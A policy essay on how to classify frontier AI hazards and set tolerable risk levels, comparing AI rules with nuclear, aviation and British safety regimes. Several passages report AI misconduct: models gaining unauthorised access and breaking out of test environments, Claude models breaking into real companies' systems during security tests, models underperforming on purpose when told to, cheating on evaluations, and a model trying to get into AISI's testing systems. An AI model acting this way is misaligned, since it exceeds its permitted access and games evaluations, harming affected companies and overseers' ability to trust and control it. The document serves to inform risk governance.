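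Tests miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, and they can miss harm that several models cause together. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic's safety policy for defining a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Models acting together, or one model inside a larger system, might cause a disaster that no test of a single model would predict. A possible remedy, based on the nuclear rule on shared ventilation, is to classify AI agents together if they share memory, tools or instructions.

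A company can also avoid a capability trigger by giving the model few attempts and no tools during testing, then reporting the low score. Any low score is less reliable still if the model can detect that it is being tested. The regulator therefore has to set a minimum level of effort for the tests, and probably repeat some of them.

Results are also hard to compare when each company sets its own risk tiers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favours standard tiers with safeguards matched to each. It notes that risk management is usually discussed one company at a time, although society bears the combined risk from all of them.

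### The size of the developer

SB 53 adds a revenue test to the compute threshold. Developers over the threshold have some basic transparency duties. Those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks. It still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts the law into effect.

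Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the rules by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing falls below the revenue threshold, whatever models it has trained. Annual spending on AI research would be a better measure, though companies would have more room to argue about what to include.

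Some people would go further and regulate mainly the developer instead of the model. Their best argument is that much of the danger arises inside the company before any release. Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that AI agents have broken out of test environments. Rules that apply only once a model goes on sale come too late for such incidents. Security, staff training and control over internal agents also belong to the company rather than to a particular model, so an inspector can examine them once instead of after each monthly update.

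The number of companies is manageable too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A regulator could know five companies well. A company also could not escape oversight by making one training run smaller.

Rules that cover only the largest developers can miss dangerous models made by others. A smaller company may reach the same dangerous ability a year later with less money, and anyone can fine-tune a published model. Such rules also burden a large company's harmless products if every duty depends on the company's size. It makes more sense to base duties about security and internal use on the developer, and duties about release on each model's capability. A small company with a dangerous model would then still have to meet the release rules.

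### Intended use

The EU also regulates AI systems by purpose. Systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing can count as high-risk, in which case their providers have to manage the risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. This approach suits harms that depend on where and how a system is used. A model that ranks job applicants can discriminate even if it took little compute to train, and neither a compute threshold nor a test for weapons knowledge would identify it.

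Classifying uses takes the regulator little effort but takes more from the many businesses that have to work out whether their product is on the list. Some providers can legally avoid the stricter duties by documenting their judgement that their system performs only a narrow procedural task. Others can prohibit a use in their terms of service and do little to prevent it.

A trigger based on intended purpose hardly works for the worst harms. Attackers do not declare their purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The trigger can miss even a specialised model. MegaSyn's makers built it to find medicines, but it also proposed nerve agents.

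### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would apply the graded approach directly to AI. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common set of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners embedded in the companies would check the safeguards.

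The proposal cites both the nuclear categories and the CDC's biosafety levels as models, but it does not say what officials would measure in place of grams of plutonium. The nuclear thresholds work because engineers can calculate the dose from the quantity of material. Compute seems closest to such a quantity, since anyone can add it up to a single number, but no one can similarly calculate deaths from the number of computing operations.

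A test score measures the hazard more directly. Officials could start from a harm, such as an untrained person producing a known pathogen, and work back to the score at which a model makes that feasible. They would still need to know how often people who have a model's help would succeed, which depends on materials, skill and policing. Quantity also means something different for AI than for plutonium, because a company can run a million copies of one model.

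Biosafety levels are therefore the better pattern. Experts can assign a model to a level based on the kind of harm it makes possible and the existing defences against that harm. They can keep a doubtful case at the stricter level until tests justify a lower one. Each hazard would need its own scale, because biological and cyber risks cannot be added in a common unit. The highest of the three results could then set the model's level, much as the higher of two results does for a nuclear facility.

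Loss of control would be the hardest to grade. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Those terms describe how far control has failed, so they are easier to apply to an incident than to an unreleased model. Six months may be enough to write a first version of the scale, but not to settle it. The Department of Energy issued its nuclear standard in 1992 and was still updating the thresholds in 2018.

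### Open-weight models

If regulators put an open-weight model in too lenient a class, they can't undo the mistake, because moving the model to a stricter class doesn't affect the copies already in circulation. The House of Commons committee lists the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps it wants the British government to fill.

American policy seemed to be moving the other way in August 2026. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that a voluntary review of advanced models for cybersecurity risks would exempt open-weight models. The plan followed Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June. Their article relies on three unnamed sources, and the White House had not yet published the plan.

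One reason for such an exemption is that open models were less capable than the best American closed ones. Another is that many come from Chinese developers whom a voluntary American review would not reach, and a slow review might push users towards those developers. Independent researchers also benefit from models whose internals they can study.

However, the argument from capability does not justify exempting all open models. If they are too weak to be dangerous, a capability threshold already leaves them out, and it will cover them when they improve. A blanket exemption would wrongly continue after they catch up, which may take less than a year. The argument from competition is stronger, because holding back an American model achieves little if people can already download an equivalent Chinese one. That is a reason to judge each release by the harm it makes possible beyond what people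 can already do.

The EU exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. California's law has no exemption for open weights, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has the same duties as one that keeps them private.

Two of the nuclear rules suggest how to classify an open model before its release. First, managers may leave a sealed source out of the inventory only after it has passed its tests. An open model's safeguards are not a reliable seal, because users can remove them, so testers should grade the model without them. Second, managers count the largest inventory a building will ever hold. The equivalent is to grade a model by what it could do after outsiders have fine-tuned it and connected it to better tools. Testers can try this before release, but not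 with tools that don't exist yet, so the class needs a safety margin. There is no agreed way to set the size of that margin.

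## Setting a tolerable level of risk

A hazard class determines which safeguards a developer has to build, but some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough. American nuclear officials went decades without putting a figure on tolerable risk. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they planned for pessimistic accidents and required several layers of protection, but did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?" Nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own advisers pressed for a clearer answer, and the NRC adopted one in 1986.

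### Nuclear safety goals

The 1986 policy starts with two qualitative goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

The NRC then turned "no significant risk" into a ratio. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. Guidance for newer reactor designs expresses these limits as yearly risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. The NRC chose 0.1% by judgement, and many in the industry had wanted 1%. It thought 0.1% was low enough that neighbours would have no special reason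 to worry, but did not claim that any higher risk would be significant.

Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 2 million, so in practice the NRC works with events that happen earlier in an accident. It looks for a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation, and a chance below 1 in 100,000 of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can evacuate. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at both limits would damage a core about once a century and have a large early release about once in a thousand years. (Engineers estimate these chances by combining the probabilities of smaller failures.)

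Neither figure is a licence condition. The NRC decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and called the core damage figure a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". Officials use it to judge whether their rules as a whole are strict enough, and whether a new rule would improve safety enough to justify imposing it on existing plants. If a plant exceeds either limit, the NRC expects its owner to propose only modifications that do not increase the risk.

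Stand-ins like these can change a policy without anyone intending it. The NRC had also proposed limiting the chance of a "large release" to 1 in a million a year, and its staff spent several years trying to define the term. They found that every definition made the limit far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and gave up in 1993.

The goals limit the risk to each individual, so they are the same for a plant with a thousand neighbours as for one with a million. They also contain no limit on land contamination, although NRC staff acknowledged after Chernobyl that it can be a major loss. In 2000 the staff advised against adding such a limit because their methods for predicting land contamination were weak, and the NRC again declined to add one after Fukushima.

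### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators based their tolerable level of risk on the accident record. The European guidance *AMJ 25.1309* puts the historical rate of serious accidents at about one per million flight hours, and attributes about 10% of them to failures in the aircraft's systems. That gives a target of one serious accident per 10 million flight hours caused by all the systems together.

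An engineer designing the brakes cannot check a target that covers the whole aircraft. Regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them. This turned a target of one in 10 million for the aircraft into a limit of one in a billion for each condition. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, says the hundred was arbitrary. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three accidents per 10 million hours instead of one.

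Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives a different account of the starting point. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million hours, so a 10% share for aircraft systems would have been four per 10 million. Regulators chose one per 10 million because they wanted an improvement. Both accounts give the same target, but in the first it kept safety at its existing level, while in Vertical's it required a fourfold improvement.

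The limit is based partly on data and partly on convention. The convention has lasted because each engineering team can check its own system against it, and because everyone uses the same unit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains how to calculate an "average probability per flight hour". The manufacturer describes an average flight, works out the chance of the failure over many such flights, and divides by the length of the flight. A shared unit also lets regulators extend the limit to aircraft without a track record. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas.

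The FAA does not apply the calculation to everything on an aircraft. So many different events can lead to an evacuation that no one can estimate how likely escape slides or emergency lighting are to fail when people need them. The FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. This is a useful precedent for AI, where it is normal to face scenarios that no one has listed.

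### The British tolerability framework

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands instead of setting a single limit. HSE published the first version in 1988 for nuclear power, after a recommendation from Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE's 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extends the framework to other hazards.

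| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in rare cases |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep existing controls, and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

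The test of what is "reasonably practicable" compares costs with benefits and deliberately favours safety. Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 neighbours, and new valves would cut each one's yearly risk of death from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000. The valves would prevent 0.04 deaths a year, or one death over 25 years. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million. The owner could not refuse to fit the valves merely because they cost £1.5 million, since refusal is justified only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

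The upper limits seldom affect what operators have to do. In 1999–2000, the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Most of the pressure on operators comes from the duty to keep reducing risk. For most hazards, HSE starts with recognised good practice, whatever the estimated risk, so it can regulate a factory without first agreeing on a probability. New hazards are harder to regulate because there is no established good practice. HSE demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly where harm would be irreversible.

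Public concern can also outweigh accident statistics when governments decide what to regulate. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run some adventure activities, even though the historical death rate was low.

### How much rarer a larger disaster must be

Limits on individual risk don't restrict how many people a single accident could kill. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for each of 60 million people might mean 60 separate deaths a year, or one accident in a million years that kills all of them. Safety analysts distinguish the two with an FN-curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people.

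HSE fixed one point on this graph by treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. (Anthropic's draft bill on AI also has a 50-death test.) HSE's limit comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements "just tolerable".

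To apply the criterion to larger disasters, someone has to decide how quickly the limit should fall as the number of deaths rises. A simple formula is

limit = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^b

where b is the slope. If b is 1, the limit falls in simple proportion, so an accident that kills twice as many people must be half as likely. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50, so the limit is 1 in 5,000 × 20,000, or 1 in 100 million a year. If b is 2, the limit falls with the square of the deaths. It must then be 20,000 × 20,000 times lower than 1 in 5,000, which is 1 in 2 trillion.

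| Deaths | Slope of 1 | Slope of 1.2 | Slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 720 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The slope of 1.2 has a precedent. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed using a coefficient of 1.2 to count early deaths in large accidents somewhat more heavily than the same number of deaths spread over small ones. The NRC did not include this weighting in its 1986 goals.

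We can't tell from accident records which column is right, because the columns reflect different judgements about how bad a death is, not different estimates of how often accidents happen. A slope of 1 counts a death the same in any accident, while a slope of 2 counts each death in the million-death disaster 20,000 times as much as a death in the 50-death accident. People who favour a steep slope can argue that a very large disaster also destroys the hospitals, government and trade that survivors need. Their opponents can reply that a steep slope diverts money from preventing common accidents, which kill more people in total.

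One reason to choose a slope above 1 is that at exactly 1, as with a Pareto exponent of 1, every tenfold band of accident sizes adds equally to expected deaths. A regulator who wants very large disasters to contribute less than small ones needs a steeper line. But slopes of 1.2 and 2 both meet that condition, and the limits they set for a million deaths differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

HSE would not endorse using its criterion this way without further argument. The criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, and HSE doubts that it holds even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. The calculation is still useful for AI because it makes people choose a slope openly. Anyone who accepts a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths has set a limit 100 times looser than the proportional one.

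### Who sets the limit for AI

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with four other industries. They found that in those industries governments define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it, whereas AI companies both defined the acceptable risk and were the ones to show that they met it.

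| Industry | Who sets the acceptable risk | How they express it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | National regulators | Yearly accident frequencies, or the duty to reduce risk in Britain |
| Food | National regulators, following international guidelines | Maximum residues and daily intakes |
| Medicines | National or European regulators | A judgement that each drug's benefits outweigh its risks |
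| Aviation | National or European regulators, under international standards | Probability of failure per flight hour, alongside design rules |
| Advanced AI, October 2024 | Mostly the developers | Descriptions of dangerous abilities |

The comparison makes the older industries look slightly more exact than they are. Behrens and Özcan describe the American core damage figure as something operators must demonstrate, but the NRC declined to make it a requirement. They also report that France's limit on core damage is ten times stricter than the American one, so regulators have reached different answers for similar technology. They call the acceptable level of risk a judgement call. The important difference is that AI developers can make that judgement themselves, whereas a French nuclear operator cannot choose the American limit.

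In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had different policies on how much risk to tolerate. Anthropic's policy was to stop developing and deploying a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's policy for a broadly similar ability was to stop deployment but continue development, which would leave a dangerous model inside the company that someone could steal.

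Later frameworks still lack these numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level and to avoid "severe harm", but defined neither term and had no criterion for risks from misaligned models. The evaluators accepted that the science of AI risk assessment is immature, but argued that a company that releases models already has some tolerance, so it should state the largest probability and severity of harm it will accept.

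The European Union has moved part of the way towards outside control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which includes justifying their criteria for accepting risk. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) points out that providers still choose those criteria and have wide discretion over what counts as justifying them. Officials can ask a company why it accepted a risk, but they have no public limit to compare that risk with.

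### Capability thresholds as a stand-in

Most developers judge whether a model's risk is acceptable by setting thresholds for what the model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that these capability thresholds serve as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. They are practical because testers can measure whether a model helps a novice plan a laboratory procedure, but not how many novices want to start an epidemic. They also give engineers something to check before release, much as the core damage figure does for a reactor.

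The weakness of a capability threshold is that it can represent very different levels of risk. Suppose a model raises an untrained attacker's chance of producing a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 3%, and a company decides that this is just below its threshold. If one person makes an attempt every ten years, the model adds about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. If ten people try each year, it adds about 17 percentage points. The company has accepted an added yearly risk between 1 in 500 and 1 in 6 without specifying in its policy where in that range the risk falls. Readers of the policy see a technical description of an ability and may not notice that the company has decided how much danger the public should bear.

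In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose stating the tolerable risk directly. Their example is that a model must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause X amount of economic damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, and it makes the value judgement explicit because someone has to choose X and Y.

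A number can also depend on judgements that readers don't see. Participants at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris warned that probabilities can look more objective than they are, according to an OECD account also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That choice risks overstating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing one. It is defensible, but a reader who saw only the final score would not know about it. Martino Lena wants regulators to publish a list of the steps where such choices arise, so that every company has to disclose the choices it made.

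It is better to use both kinds of threshold and publish the reasoning that connects them. A regulator would state the tolerable risk, then the assumed number of attackers and their chance of success, then the test score at which a model would exceed that risk. The NRC's failed attempt to define a large release is a warning against skipping the middle step, because a threshold chosen without it may be far stricter or looser than the goal behind it.

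### The missing unit of exposure

A limit on the probability of catastrophe must also specify the unit over which that probability is measured. Airlines measure risk per flight hour and nuclear regulators measure it per reactor-year, but AI has no agreed equivalent. The choice can completely change what a limit allows. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per query means about one catastrophe a day, while the same chance per model means a catastrophe would almost certainly never happen.

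A limit on risk per query suits small, frequent harms such as bad medical advice, which tend to rise with use. It works badly for terrorism. If requests for homework help double the number of queries while the number of determined attackers stays the same, the risk per query halves, so a company could meet the limit by attracting harmless traffic. The limit is also useless for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot count queries run on other people's computers.

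A limit per model avoids those problems but doesn't account for the number of models. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a major cyberattack. Twenty models that each just meet the limit could together add about 2 percentage points. The total is even harder to control if each company measures its model against whatever its rivals have already released. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines for marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

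For the largest harms, it makes the most sense to set a yearly limit for society as a whole and divide it among developers, much as aviation divides its limit by a hundred. Suppose a legislature chose 1 in 100 million a year as the limit for an AI disaster that kills a million people. Divided equally among five frontier developers, that would give each a limit of 1 in 500 million a year. If each developer had four models in use, the limit for each model would be 1 in 2 billion a year. Equal shares would be as arbitrary as aviation's choice of a hundred, and existing developers' shares would shrink whenever a new developer arrived.

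No test could show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 2 billion, so a regulator that made it a condition of release would have to refuse every model or accept invented estimates. Officials could still use the limit as a goal, as the NRC does, to judge whether their rules are strict enough. In the meantime, the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would apply, because inspectors can enforce it without a reliable probability. If police later found that ten times as many people were attempting attacks as the regulator had assumed, the regulator could tighten the capability threshold at once, without reopening the argument about how many deaths are tolerable.

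## Estimating the hazard and allowing for what the estimate misses

Someone has to estimate the risk from a reactor or an AI model before officials can compare it with a tolerable level. Nuclear engineers have the most developed method, probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of the failures that could lead to an accident. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, summarizes the method in three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

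### A small event tree

Analysts pick an event that could start an accident and follow it forward, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat and needs cooling. Two diesel generators start automatically, and either one can run the cooling pumps. Each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, a steam-driven pump takes over, which fails one time in 20. Its controls run on batteries, so workers have a few hours to restore power. One time in ten, they don't restore it in time.

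| After the outside power fails | Calculation | Yearly chance | Core damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.1 × 0.9996 | About 1 in 10 | No |
| Both fail, the pump works, workers restore power | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.9 | About 1 in 29,000 | No |
| Both fail, the pump works, workers do not restore power | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.1 | About 1 in 263,000 | Yes |
| Both fail and the pump fails | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 1 in 500,000 | Yes |

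The two damaging paths add up to about 1 in 172,000 a year. In a full assessment, analysts repeat this calculation for every starting event they can think of.

The 1-in-50 figure for a generator comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. If the generator fails when either its fuel pump or its starter fails, and each fails once in 100 attempts, analysts add the two chances to get 1 in 50. If the generator failed only when both parts did, analysts would multiply the chances instead.

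Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several parts, as when a mechanic maintains two pumps in the same wrong way. Suppose one generator failure in ten has a cause that stops both generators. The yearly chance of core damage then rises to about 1 in 30,000. With a third generator, the chance would be 1 in 8.6 million if failures were independent, but about 1 in 34,000 if the shared cause would stop the third generator too.

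### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers tried to calculate such odds for two decades before they made progress. General Electric abandoned an attempt in the 1950s, partly because, according to Bartel, neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both reactors and statistics. In the 1960s, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimated the annual chance of a catastrophic accident at a reactor to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The commission did not believe the estimate, attributed the error to common-cause failures and left the work unpublished.

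The first full calculation was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. They expected few meltdowns to kill anyone quickly. With 100 plants running, they put the average American's chance of such a death at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for car accidents. They thought their accident probabilities might be five times too high or too low.

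After complaints in Congress that the study sounded too certain, the NRC asked seven outside experts to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees but found the study's error bounds "greatly understated". They said the study had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt poorly with common-cause failures. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes mattered as little as it concluded. Because no tree can contain every possible sequence, they wrote, a result is always open to revision. They also found the study so hard to follow that other experts could not check it properly.

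The reviewers would not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. Some of its errors exaggerated the danger, because it did not account for workers improvising during an accident, as they had in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that its error bars were much too narrow.

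In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped, and part of the core melted. The study had ranked small losses of coolant like this one as more important than the huge pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on. That ranking was useful even though nobody could trust the study's totals. Lewis and colleagues had recommended using the method to direct research and inspections towards the weakest points.

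The world's power reactors have operated for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's estimate implies about one core melt. There have been five, in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Partial melts at some early gas-cooled and experimental reactors would raise the count. Five in 20,000 is 1 in 4,000, which is at the pessimistic end of the study's factor-of-five uncertainty range.

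The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the study covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. If we count accidents instead of reactors, the chance of three or more would be about 8% even if the estimate were right. The record is much harder to reconcile with the industry's reply, which implies that there would probably have been no meltdowns yet.

### What a clean record can prove

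In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience without a core melt, and noted that this gave at best an upper bound on the risk. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Three hundred clean reactor-years therefore showed only that melts happen less than once in 100 reactor-years. Confirming the NRC's figure for core damage of 1 in 10,000 a year would have taken 30,000 clean reactor-years, more than all the world's reactors have run.

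Confirming that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. If one failure occurred, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

For mechanical parts, engineers get around this by testing components separately and multiplying, as in the event tree. They cannot do the same with software, which does not wear out. A program with a fault in it fails every time it meets the input that triggers the fault, and nobody knows how many such inputs are left. Regulators therefore assign aircraft software no failure probability at all. They grade it by the damage a failure could do and demand more rigorous development for the higher grades. The usual standard, DO-178C, has five levels:

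| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition, shown to change a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

This has worked well for decades, but it makes software safe only if the requirements and the hazard grade are both right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a control program acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The program did what its designers had specified. Boeing had rated a failure of the program as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to react within seconds.

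Like the nuclear hazard categories, the software levels are a graded approach, but their detailed objectives would not carry over to AI. Engineers trace each Level A requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but a language model has no lines of code for "do not help with a nerve agent". Its behaviour comes from billions of parameters set in training, and nobody yet knows which development practices reliably produce a safe model.

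### Defence in depth and the design basis

Reactor designers had to protect the public long before they could calculate the odds of an accident, and at first they relied on distance. In the late 1940s a committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people away from a reactor by a distance, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor needed five miles, and a large modern one, at about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need 17. The committee justified the formula by citing its own ignorance. The formula soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, a remote government site in Washington state, where the required zones extended past the site boundary.

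The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how design-basis accidents, conservative design and defence in depth replaced distance. The design basis is the set of accidents a plant must withstand. In Bartel's example, designers had to plan for a loss of outside power, which was credible, but not for a meteor strike. Nobody needed a probability beyond judging which accidents were credible, and an inspector could check whether the plant would withstand each one.

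Defence in depth protects against mistakes in the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels of it. Good design and construction prevent faults, control systems correct small ones, and emergency systems handle the design-basis accidents. If those systems fail, further equipment and procedures limit a core melt, and evacuation plans protect people living nearby.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high hit the site. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of 5.7 metres. Water flooded generators in the basements, the switchgear that distributed their power, and some of the backup batteries. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. Workers had to find valves in the dark without working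 instruments. The earthquake and tsunami had also damaged roads and telephone lines that officials needed for the evacuation, so a single cause had weakened every level of protection from emergency cooling to evacuation.

A few generators survived the flood because, unlike the others, they were air-cooled and stood above the water. Two of them still could not supply power, because the water had reached their switchgear. A third had intact connections, and workers used it to save reactors 5 and 6.

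In the small event tree, a flood that strikes once in 1,000 years and disables everything would contribute about 30 times as much risk as all the listed paths together, even after allowing for the shared fault in the generators. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company treated this as hypothetical and asked for more study. After the accident, American regulators required plants to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places. This equipment is useful whatever disabled the permanent systems, so nobody has to predict the cause.

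### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that adding layers of protection could make a system less safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex, so that small faults interact in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so that the effects spread before anyone can step in. Safety devices add parts and connections of their own. At Three Mile Island, a misleading indicator led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

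Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations train constantly, reward people for reporting mistakes, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier's deck, even the most junior sailor can halt a landing.

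Both theories are hard to test. Perrow did not say how often accidents should happen, so a long period without accidents does not refute him. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using near misses with American nuclear weapons, where they predicted different things, and found more support for Perrow. Both theories may be right, since good organisation can make accidents rarer without eliminating them.

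*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes events like the accidents Perrow wrote about. Claude models broke into real companies' systems four times during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. The usual safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests. Each of these conditions might have been harmless without the others.

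Anthropic's response somewhat resembled the practices described in the Berkeley research on high-reliability organizations. It published the incidents, found that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some, and then searched 481 million. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so they have less time to perfect their routines than carrier crews, who work for years with aircraft that hardly change.

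### Estimates of AI risk

Most evidence about AI hazards comes from capability evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and score the results. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, had tested more than 30 leading systems by late 2025. Scores can be too high or too low. They are too low if testers give the model poor tools or if it holds back. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's results by the law firm CMS, reports that models could underperform when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of them doing so unprompted.

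Cheating inflates a model's scores. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating and treats the measured rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. In one cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems.

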